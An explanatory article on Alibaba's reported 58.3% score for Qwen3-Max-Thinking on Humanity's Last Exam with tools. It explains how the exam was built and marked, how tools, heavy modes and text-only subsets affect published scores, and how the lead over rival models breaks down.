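# Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of 58.3 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools

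## What Humanity's Last Exam asks and how answers are marked

On 26 January 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that its reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had correctly answered 58.3% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with access to web search and a tool for running code. The model achieved this score in heavy mode, in which, according to Alibaba Cloud, it works on a question in several rounds and uses extra computation. In the standard setting, which Alibaba used for its main results table, it scored 49.8% with tools.

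HLE is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it and released it in January 2025. The Center is a San Francisco research organisation that works on large-scale risks from AI, and Scale AI is a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They released HLE because older tests had become too easy to show which of the leading models was better. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, these models were answering more than 90% of the questions correctly. In Scale AI's launch announcement, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recalled that the best model scored under 10% on his MATH benchmark in 2021 and that scores passed 90% within three years.

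### How the makers collected and filtered the questions

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, from a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to submit an answer and a worked explanation with each question. Questions had to be original and have one answer that specialists would accept and that a simple web search would not find. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction.

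Models tried each question before any reviewer read it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models of the time, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these and suggested improvements, which left some 6,000 candidates. The organisers and a smaller group of trained reviewers chose the final set from those. They also kept a private set to check later whether models had merely been fitted to the public questions.

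The filter admitted questions that a particular handful of models had missed, so those models were bound to do badly. On the final set of 2,500 questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design, and they attribute the few correct answers to randomness in the models' output. A different model of the same ability would probably have done somewhat better, because its mistakes would not have exactly matched those used to filter the questions. Some of the early rise in scores can therefore be explained without a large gain in ability.

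The review guidelines allowed three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution that would take longer than five, which left room for errors in the answer key. The makers intended the exam to be closed-book. Their guidelines told second-round reviewers to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a long calculation or a computer program, since the models under test had no such tools.

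### 2,500 questions, not 3,000

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI's leaderboard page for the exam, dates the final count of 2,500 questions to 3 April 2025, after an intermediate version with 2,700. VentureBeat's coverage of Alibaba's result used the figure of 3,000 from the launch announcement, which was by then nearly ten months out of date.

The makers removed questions with confirmed errors, which outsiders had reported under a paid scheme that closed on 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model answered a question correctly with search but not without it, a person checked the question, and the makers removed it if the answer was easy to find. They replaced some of the removed questions with ones from a reserve pool. The search models were versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, so the check was limited to what those systems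 could find in early 2025. A stronger search agent may find answers that they missed.

The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam. It keeps correcting this copy and has replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Scores on HLE-Rolling are not interchangeable with scores on the fixed set of 2,500 questions.

### Subjects and formats

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, describes the finished exam. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other fields 9%. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, including chess, musicology and classical ballet. Because so many questions are in mathematics,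 a model strong in mathematics can get a good overall score with patchy knowledge of other fields.

About 14% of the questions require understanding an image as well as text. 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, and the other 76% are "exact-match" questions, which call for a short answer such as a number, a name or a formula. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would add less than 5 points to the score on average.

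One of the published sample questions is from ecology and concerns a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. It is a sesamoid, a bone that sits inside a tendon, like the kneecap, and it is embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The sample gives the bone's location in precise anatomical terms, followed by the question "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?" The answer is a single number. Answering requires knowing a piece of anatomy that few people know but no long reasoning, whereas many of the mathematics questions need a chain of deductions. Some entries are closer to a hard pub quiz. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives this example: "In Greek mythology, who was Jason's maternal great-grandfather?"

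### Marking an answer

The model under test receives the question with an instruction to reply with an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second language model, which was OpenAI's o3-mini for the makers' own results, then marks the reply. This judge receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, extracts the final answer from the reply, and checks whether it matches the reference. It is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the reference. Numerical answers may be off by a small margin, but anything ambiguous or not equivalent counts as wrong. Accuracy, the figure that developers quote, is the share of questions on which the judge finds a match.

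"Exact match" is therefore a loose name, since the judge has to recognise the same answer in another form. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the key gives cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) and the model answers cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The judge uses a half-angle identity to show that the two are equal and marks the answer correct, whereas a character-by-character comparison would have marked it wrong.

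Explanations receive no marks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public collection of marked replies, includes one from Gemini 3 Pro that was marked correct although it consists only of the letter C and a full stop. On a chemistry question whose key lists three organic compounds, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote a long structural analysis and scored zero. A lucky guess scores as much as a sound derivation, and a right answer scores zero if the key is wrong.

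The choice of judge model can also change a score slightly. Scale Labs warns that different judge models and instructions may produce different marks in borderline cases, such as how precise a number must be, and asks developers to publish the judge model and instructions they used. When two companies mark their own models, part of a small gap between their scores may come from differences in marking.

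The stated confidence is used to calculate calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets about 70% of its answers right where it states 70% confidence, and its calibration error is close to zero. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1 stated an average confidence of 93% on HLE but answered 8.0% of the questions correctly, and had a calibration error of 83%. The 58.3 is an accuracy score and does not take calibration into account.

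### Tools, extra computation and the text-only subset

Three conditions vary from one published HLE score to the next, and a bare percentage hides all of them.

With tools, a model may search the web and run code while it answers. Without them, it must rely on reasoning and what it retained from training. Qwen3-Max-Thinking has a search tool, a code interpreter and a memory for earlier material, and it selects among them automatically.

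Test-time scaling means using more computation while a model answers, without retraining it, to improve its answers. The model can reason for longer, or make several independent attempts at a question and combine them into one answer, which is called parallel sampling and aggregation. Alibaba's heavy mode is a multi-round form of test-time scaling.

More computation improves accuracy only up to a point. The *Nature* paper sorts the replies of six reasoning models by length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Accuracy rises steadily with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then falls. The longest replies may be to the hardest questions, so the fall does not necessarily mean that longer reasoning reduces accuracy.

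Many published scores cover only part of the exam, such as the text-only subset, which leaves out every question that needs an image. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses 2,158 text-only questions for its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* so that it can include models that cannot process images, and it allows each model one answer per question. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, gives the same count. The choice between the full exam and the subset made little difference for the models of early 2025. For example, o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam and 7.8% on the text-only questions. The difference may be larger for later models if their skill with images lags further behind their skill with text.

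### How much of a score is chance

Even with all these conditions fixed, a score on 2,500 questions is an estimate. Another 2,500 of the same difficulty would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the usual size of that difference:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point. On the 2,158 text-only questions the result is about 1.1 points.

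Han and colleagues draw their error bars as 95% intervals, with a margin of 1.96 times the standard error. For scores near 50% on the full exam, the margin is about 2 points either way. Scale Labs prints such a margin beside each score on its leaderboard and counts one model as better than another only if their intervals do not overlap, which near 50% requires a gap of almost 4 points. This rule is cautious because, if the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.8 would already pass the usual 95% test.

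By either standard, chance in the selection of questions does not explain the 8.5-point gap between Alibaba's two figures. But the formula covers only that kind of chance. A different set of tools, a more lenient judge, errors in the answer key or answers that a model finds on the web can also shift a score, and the error bars do not include these effects.

### What a high score would mean

Before any model had scored highly on HLE, its makers wrote in the *Nature* paper that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge of cutting-edge science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". This is because every HLE question presents a problem that somebody has already framed, with a known answer that fits on a line. A researcher has to find the problem first and often cannot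 look up whether the solution is right. Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question, said that doing well on HLE is "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence, according to Live Science.

The exam's makers did not say what score would count as high. In the preprint, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025, but did not say whether they meant with or without tools. There is also no firm human score to compare with a model's. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, and *ReThinker* gives a similar figure, but the makers' published results cover only models. Expert reviewers disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, so 90% looks too high for people marked against that key.

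## Scores with tools and repeated attempts before January 2026

In the first weeks after the exam's release, no model answered more than about one question in eight correctly. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) lists scores of 3.3% for GPT-4o, 3.8% for Grok-2, 4.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6.2% for Google's Gemini Thinking and 9.1% for o1. On the text-only subset, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4% and o3-mini scored 13.0% at its high effort setting. OpenAI used the original exam of more than 3,000 questions, which probably explains why GPT-4o and o1 scored slightly higher than they did on the final 2,500.

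By the end of the year, a few systems were answering half the exam's questions correctly. Part of the rise came from better models, and the rest from tools and repeated attempts. Developers combined tools and repeated attempts differently and used either question set, so one model could have several scores. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had at least five from its launch alone, ranging from 25.4% to 50.7%.

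### Deep research and the first browsing scores

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 as an agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps on its own. It searches the web, reads pages and PDFs, runs Python code and takes 5 to 30 minutes per request. OpenAI built it on a version of its o3 model, then unreleased, and trained it on tasks that required a browser and Python. It scored 26.6% on HLE, about twice o3-mini's score and nearly three times o1's. OpenAI reported that the largest gains over o1 were in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics.

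The result changed expectations of how long the exam would stay difficult for models. McKenna (2025), in *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*, quoted Frank Downing, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, who thought models could saturate the exam within 12 months. McKenna also reported Hendrycks's view that models would match humans on this kind of test once they passed 50%.

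Browsing does not account for the whole 17.5-point gain from o1 to deep research, because deep research used o3, a much stronger model than o1. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a news article on the launch of Grok 4, o3 scored 21% without tools and 24.9% with them. On those figures, about 12 of the points came from the better model and perhaps 5 or 6 from browsing. The split is rough, since OpenAI had tuned the deep research version of o3 for browsing and had tested it on the older set of questions. That set still contained the searchable questions that the exam's makers removed that spring, so deep research may have had an easier exam than later agents.

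A rival product followed within two weeks. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported 21.1% for its own research agent on 14 February.

### Larger gains from tools

The benefit of tools grew over the rest of 2025. The table below compares eight models with and without them. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 come from the same article on Grok 4's launch, and those for Grok 4 come from Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The later models' scores come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI's page *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025).

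| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 21 | 24.9 | about 4 |
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (text-only subset) | 23.9 | 44.9 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 25.7 | 42.7 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 |

Scores without tools hardly moved from Grok 4 in July to GPT-5.1 in November, while the best score with tools rose by several points. Developers had started to train models to use tools instead of just attaching a search engine. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes how the model learned to choose its own search queries and run code through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives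 the example of a doctoral-level mathematics problem that the model solved in 23 such rounds. Some of the gain may also have come from answers that the models found online, since copies of the exam were on the web by then.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools, 11 points above GPT-5.1 and almost as high as Grok 4 with tools. It gained less from tools than most models released since July, perhaps because it could already answer many of the questions that other models had to look up.

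### Grok 4 Heavy

The other way to raise a score was to use repeated attempts, as xAI did with Grok 4 Heavy. It released Heavy alongside Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 for subscribers to a new, higher tier. The company calls the method parallel test-time compute and says it lets the model consider several hypotheses at once. It does not say how many attempts Heavy made at each exam question.

xAI announced Heavy as the first model to score 50% on HLE. The exact figure was 50.7%, with Python and internet access, and it applies to the text-only subset. On the full exam, again with tools, Heavy scored 44.4%. The article on the launch that gives o3's scores mistakenly describes the 44.4% as a result without tools.

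Grok 4 Heavy's two scores are hard to reconcile. On the 2,158 text-only questions, 50.7% is about 1,094 correct answers. On all 2,500 questions, 44.4% is 1,110. If one system produced both results, it answered only about 16 of the 342 image questions correctly (under 5%). The ordinary Grok 4 scored 41.0% on the text-only subset and 38.6% on the full exam, which implies about 80 correct image answers (23%). Extra attempts should not make a model so much worse at images. xAI may have used more computation on the text-only run, in which case the difference in questions does not fully explain the 6.3-point gap.

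### Kimi K2 Thinking's heavy mode

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and documented its tests in more detail than xAI or OpenAI did. In heavy mode, the model makes eight attempts at a question in parallel, then reviews them and writes a final answer. This raised its HLE score from 44.9% to 51.0%. Both figures are for the text-only subset, although the text of the launch post gives the 44.9% as an HLE score without mentioning the subset.

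In the ordinary tests with tools, the model could search, browse and run code, with up to 120 steps per question and up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning per step. Moonshot used o3-mini to grade the answers, following the exam makers' instructions. It also blocked access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, because copies of the exam's answers can appear there. Moonshot does not list the tools for heavy mode separately, but Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* includes the 51.0% among scores with tools.

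Moonshot's comparison table mixes scores from different question sets. It compares Moonshot's text-only score of 51.0% with 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, also text-only, and 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's version of GPT-5 for harder questions. Zoom lists the 42.0% as a score on the full exam, so part of the nine-point lead over GPT-5 Pro may come from leaving out the image questions.

Moonshot AI also retested two rivals on the text-only subset, and its results show how much a score can depend on who runs the test. Grok 4 scored 38.6%, compared with the 41.0% xAI had reported for the same subset. GPT-5 with tools scored 41.7%, compared with the 35.2% OpenAI had reported for the full exam. Moonshot's GPT-5 score amounts to about 900 correct answers on the subset, while OpenAI's amounts to 880 on the whole exam, which contains that subset. The two companies must therefore have tested GPT-5 differently,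 and the tools, the time allowed or the blocked websites could each have made a difference.

Alibaba also had a heavy mode by then. On 4 November, two days before Kimi K2 Thinking appeared, it reported text-only scores for Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller search agent. Zoom's leaderboard lists the agent's scores as 32.9% in the ordinary setting and 38.3% in the heavy one.

### GPT-5.2 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in several versions, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, the standard reasoning model, and GPT-5.2 Pro, for difficult questions "where a higher-quality answer is worth the wait". With search and Python, Pro scored 50.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and Thinking scored 45.5%. Without tools, Pro scored 36.6% and Thinking scored 34.5%.

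OpenAI does not explain how Pro works in this announcement, so the case for treating it as a multi-attempt system is indirect. Moonshot had already put Pro's predecessor, GPT-5 Pro, in the heavy row of its table. The price also suggests that Pro uses much more computation per answer. OpenAI charged developers $168 per million output tokens for Pro, twelve times the $14 it charged for Thinking. The higher price could reflect repeated attempts, longer reasoning or a larger model.

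With tools, Pro scored 4.5 points higher than Thinking, somewhat less than the gains from heavy mode in Tongyi DeepResearch (5.4), Grok 4 on the full exam (5.8) and Kimi K2 Thinking (6.1). The only larger gain was Grok 4's 9.7 points on the text-only subset, and that figure depends on the 50.7% score, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's other results.

### Where 45.5 and 45.8 come from

The 45.5% for GPT-5.2-Thinking comes from the benchmark table at the end of OpenAI's announcement. The model could use search and Python, and its reasoning effort was set to "xhigh", a new setting and the highest available to developers. OpenAI ran the tests in a research environment and warns that the public ChatGPT may give slightly different output.

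OpenAI does not state which questions it used, how many attempts the model had, which model judged the answers or whether it blocked any websites. It most likely used the full exam, because GPT-5.2 can read images, OpenAI labeled text-only results when it published its deep research scores, and Zoom lists the 45.5% score under the full exam. OpenAI also likely gave the model one attempt per question, since it offered Pro separately for users who were willing to wait for a better answer.

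Gemini 3 Pro's score of 45.8% comes from Google DeepMind's product page, which lists the tools as "search and code execution". The page's table has no tool-assisted HLE score for any other model, so Google was not claiming a lead over a particular rival in this setting. The table also omits the reasoning effort, question set and number of attempts for HLE. It refers readers to a separate page on methods, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

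Google's notes on later models suggest how it probably ran the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) says that Gemini scores are "pass@1" unless otherwise stated, and that in runs with search the company blocks sites that could contain benchmark results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) defines pass@1 as a single attempt, without majority voting or parallel test-time compute. If Google followed the same rules in November 2025, the 45.8% came from one attempt per question. The question set was probably the full exam, because Zoom lists the score under the full exam, and in December Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* explicitly gave that agent's 46.4% as a score on the full set.

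Google had a more powerful setting, Deep Think. In the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google reported 41.0% for Deep Think without tools, 3.5 points above the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google did not publish a Deep Think score with tools until February 2026, after Alibaba's announcement. OpenAI had already published a score from a more powerful setting, listing 50.0% for Pro beside 45.5% for Thinking in the same table.

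The 0.3-point difference between the two rival scores is too small to be meaningful. Each score has a standard error of about one point, and small differences in testing can change a score by as much. For example, Google's table lists 26.5% for GPT-5.1 without tools, while OpenAI's lists 25.7%.

### The best scores on 25 January 2026

The table below shows the leading scores with tools on the day before Alibaba's announcement. All but one come from Zoom's leaderboard, which lists the full exam and the text-only subset separately and uses scores reported by the developers themselves. The text-only score for the standard Grok 4 comes from Moonshot, which quotes it from xAI's launch. Zoom has an interest in the ranking because its own system, Zoom Federated AI, was then first on both lists.

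The ordinary column contains standard versions of models, and the multi-attempt column contains the heavy modes and GPT-5.2 Pro. Four agents have their own column because neither the leaderboard nor Google's announcement gives the number of attempts per question. The name of Zoom's system suggests it combines several models, in which case it belongs with the multi-attempt systems.

| System | Questions | Ordinary setting | Multi-attempt setting | Attempts unknown |
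|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Federated AI | Full exam | – | – | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and Pro | Full exam (probable) | 45.5 | 50.0 | – |
| Yunjue Agent | Full exam | – | – | 48.0 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Full exam | – | – | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Full exam (probable) | 45.8 | – | – |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy | Full exam | 38.6 | 44.4 | – |
| Zoom Federated AI | Text-only | – | – | 55.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Text-only | 44.9 | 51.0 | – |
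| DeepWriter | Text-only | – | – | 50.9 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy | Text-only | 41.0 | 50.7 | – |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Text-only | 32.9 | 38.3 | – |

The exam makers forecast that models might exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Only Zoom's system did so on the full exam, scoring 53.0% on 29 December. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 50.0%.

Kimi K2 Thinking's 51.0% is the closest match in method to Alibaba's 58.3%, since both models had tools and ran in a heavy mode. Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5.2 Pro are the next closest. Alibaba's lead over the best multi-attempt score is 7 or 8 points, depending on the question set, compared with 12.5 over Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8%. The half of the table to use depends on whether Alibaba tested its model on the full exam or only on the text-only questions.

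## What Alibaba published in January 2026 and how the scores compare

Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking late on Monday, 26 January 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud, the model has more than a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Alibaba has not released their learned values (the weights), so outsiders can use the model only through Alibaba's services. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) lists the model as text-only, so it cannot take in the images that about one in seven HLE questions require.

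The scores come from a launch post by Alibaba's Qwen team, which Alibaba Cloud republished on its site. A table in the post compares the model with four rivals on 19 benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The 58.3 appears only in a later paragraph, which gives heavy-mode results for Alibaba's model alone.

Alibaba says the model performs comparably to the leading models on the 19 benchmarks. It has the top score on four of them: HLE with tools, the Chinese knowledge test C-Eval, the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2, and the November 2025 round of the HMMT mathematics competition. The table has no score for GPT-5.2-Thinking or Claude Opus 4.5 on that HMMT round.

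### The two HLE rows

The table below gives both HLE rows of the launch table, with the gain from tools worked out for each model.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 35.5 | 45.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 |

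Qwen3-Max-Thinking came fourth of the five models without tools, 7.3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. With tools it came first, 4.0 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and 4.3 ahead of GPT-5.2-Thinking.

Alibaba probably took its rivals' with-tools scores from their developers instead of running the tests itself. The 45.5 and 45.8 match what OpenAI and Google had published. A day after Alibaba published its scores, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2.5 with a table that gave the same four rival with-tools scores, according to a copy on an NVIDIA model page. Each company chose its own tools and marking, so the row does not come from a single controlled test.

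The companies disagree on one score. Alibaba gives GPT-5.2-Thinking 35.5 without tools, while OpenAI and Moonshot give it 34.5. Alibaba may have rerun the test or made a typing error. The higher score favours OpenAI and does not change the order of the models.

In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud calls the OpenAI model "GPT-5.2-Thinking-xhigh", so the comparison is with the standard version of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, not with GPT-5.2 Pro.

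### The heavy-mode figures

In heavy mode the model scored 36.5 on HLE without tools and 58.3 with them. Alibaba also reported heavy-mode results on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad-level mathematics problems). The table below shows the heavy-mode scores beside the ordinary scores from the launch table.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking, standard | Qwen3-Max-Thinking, heavy | Gemini 3 Pro |
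|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 83.9 | 91.5 | 83.3 |
| HLE without tools | 30.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| HLE with tools | 49.8 | 58.3 | 45.8 |

The launch post credits test-time scaling with "surpassing Gemini 3 Pro on key reasoning benchmarks". This is correct for four of the five benchmarks. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, Alibaba's model led only in heavy mode, and by less than a point.

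The exception is HLE without tools, where Alibaba's model, even with the extra computation, scored a point below Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary setting. That gap is well within sampling error, so the two are about level. Heavy mode was also level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which had scored 36.6, but 4.5 points behind Google's Deep Think, which had scored 41.0.

### How the 12.5-point lead divides

The gap between 58.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8 has two parts:

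58.3 − 45.8 = (58.3 − 49.8) + (49.8 − 45.8) = 8.5 + 4.0 = 12.5

Qwen3-Max-Thinking led Gemini by 4.0 points when both models ran in their ordinary settings. Heavy mode added another 8.5 points, about two thirds of the total 12.5-point lead, and Gemini's score includes no comparable extra computation. The lead over GPT-5.2-Thinking was 12.8 points, of which 4.3 came without heavy mode and 8.5 came from it.

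This division assumes that Alibaba used the same questions, tools and judge for both runs, which it did not confirm in its post. If the heavy run had better search tools, for instance, some of the 8.5 points would be due to those tools.

Gemini 3 Pro would presumably have gained from extra computation too. In most earlier cases with tools, the more powerful version of a system had scored 4.5 to 6.1 points higher than the ordinary one. A similar gain would have raised Gemini's score to between 50 and 52 and cut Alibaba's lead to roughly 6 to 8 points. This is only a rough estimate, since developers use different methods and amounts of computation.

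### Sampling error and the 4.0-point lead

If both models answered all 2,500 questions, the 4.0-point lead has a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% interval of 1.2 to 6.8 points. The lead is about 2.8 standard errors, and chance in the selection of questions would rarely produce a gap that large between two equally good models.

Under Scale AI's stricter rule, which requires that the intervals not overlap, the result depends on which questions Alibaba's model answered. On 2,500 questions, the interval for its 49.8 starts at 47.84, just above the 47.75 where the interval for 45.8 ends, so the model narrowly meets the rule. If it answered only the 2,158 text-only questions, its interval starts at 47.69 and the two overlap slightly.

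Both calculations are conservative because they treat the errors in the two scores as independent. The models answered largely the same questions, and a set that happened to be easy for one would probably have been easy for the other. Comparing the models question by question would remove much of that shared luck. For example, if exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points instead of 1.4. Alibaba's post has only the totals, so it can't be used for this comparison.

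Sampling error is therefore a smaller concern for the 4.0-point lead than whether the two models were given the same exam.

### Full exam or text-only subset

In Alibaba Cloud's copy of the launch post, both HLE rows have footnote marks, but the notes, which may have named the question set, are missing. The copy does not show whether Alibaba used the full exam or the text-only subset.

Indirect evidence suggests that Alibaba tested the model on the text-only subset. The model cannot read images, and Zoom, which cites the original Qwen post as its source, lists the 49.8 among text-only scores but lists Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 under the full exam.

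Alibaba's table also mixes question sets in at least one other place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* marks DeepSeek V3.2's HLE scores of 25.1 and 40.8 with a dagger because they are text-only. Alibaba's table lists the same two scores beside full-exam scores, with no such mark in the surviving copy.

It is also hard to believe that the scores cover the full exam. A score of 49.8% on the full exam is 1,245 correct answers. A model that cannot see images would have to get nearly all of them from the 2,158 text-only questions, a success rate of about 58%. The heavy-mode score of 58.3% would require about 68%. Zoom's text-only list, last updated in July 2026, has no score above 55.5%. Some image questions may be answerable from their wording alone, which would lower the required rates a little, but the simpler explanation is that Alibaba left the image questions out.

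#### How much the question set matters

Models generally do better on the text-only questions, and several developers have published scores on both sets. All the scores below are with tools, except those in the first row.

| System | Text-only | Full exam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, without tools | 31.5 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 Thinking | 55.5 | 54.0 | 1.5 |
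| Zoom Federated AI | 55.2 | 53.0 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 41.0 | 38.6 | 2.4 |

The table omits Grok 4 Heavy, whose 6.3-point difference is hard to reconcile with xAI's other results.

The differences are modest because image questions are a small part of the exam. If T is a model's score on the text questions and I is its score on the image questions, then

T − full score = (342 / 2,500) × (T − I) ≈ 0.14 × (T − I)

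Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2.5 with tools scored 51.8 on text questions and 39.8 on image questions. Multiplying this 12.0-point gap by 0.14 gives the roughly 1.6 points in the table.

If Gemini 3 Pro follows the same pattern, its text-only score with tools would be about 47 to 48, and Alibaba's lead in the standard setting would shrink from 4.0 points to about 2. With both models answering 2,158 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. The lead would disappear if Gemini had answered only about 21% of the image questions correctly. That seems unlikely for a model built to read images, given that Kimi K2.5 got almost 40% right.

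This correction reduces the heavy-mode lead from 12.5 points to between 10 and 11. The lead is still far larger than sampling error, though most of it still comes from extra computation.

A harsher way to make the scores comparable is to count every image question as wrong for a model that cannot process images. If Alibaba's scores are text-only, 49.8% is about 1,075 correct answers, or 43.0% of the full exam. That is below Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Thinking and about equal to Claude Opus 4.5. The heavy-mode score becomes 50.3%, which is 4.5 points above Gemini 3 Pro and equal to GPT-5.2 Pro.

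Which correction is fairer depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to compare how well models reason about written questions, the image questions are irrelevant, and the best estimate is a lead of about 2 points in the standard setting. But the exam was designed to include image questions, so being unable to read a diagram is a real limitation, and on the full exam Alibaba's model in its standard setting would probably have trailed both main rivals.

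### How the press reported the scores

In coverage of the launch, VentureBeat reported a score of 49.8 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, while two Chinese outlets reported 58.3. All three compared it with the same rival scores, 45.8 and 45.5.

The technology outlet QbitAI published one of the Chinese reports on 27 January, and the business site 36Kr republished it. 36Kr's *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026) explains test-time scaling, then gives the 58.3 as an example of its results and calls it a new record. A careful reader could work out that the score involves extra computation, but the article omits the 49.8 and does not mention that the rival models ran in their ordinary settings.

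The article also says, just before giving the scores of GPT-5.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro, that the method does better with roughly the same number of tokens. A reader could easily conclude that all three models had used similar amounts of computation. In Alibaba's post, the remark compares heavy mode with ordinary parallel sampling on Alibaba's own model.

The description of 58.3 as a record is correct, judging by the scores published by then. The highest earlier result with tools was 55.2, which Zoom's own system scored on the text-only subset. But Alibaba compared its model with GPT-5.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro in their ordinary settings, which scored several points below the best systems of the time. This made the improvement look much larger than it was.

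The other Chinese report, Song's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* for Jiemian News, gives less context. It attributes the comparison of 58.3 with 45.5 and 45.8 to Alibaba, but it doesn't name HLE, calling it only "a tool-use benchmark". It mentions test-time scaling one paragraph earlier without connecting it to the score, and it doesn't report the second, lower score.

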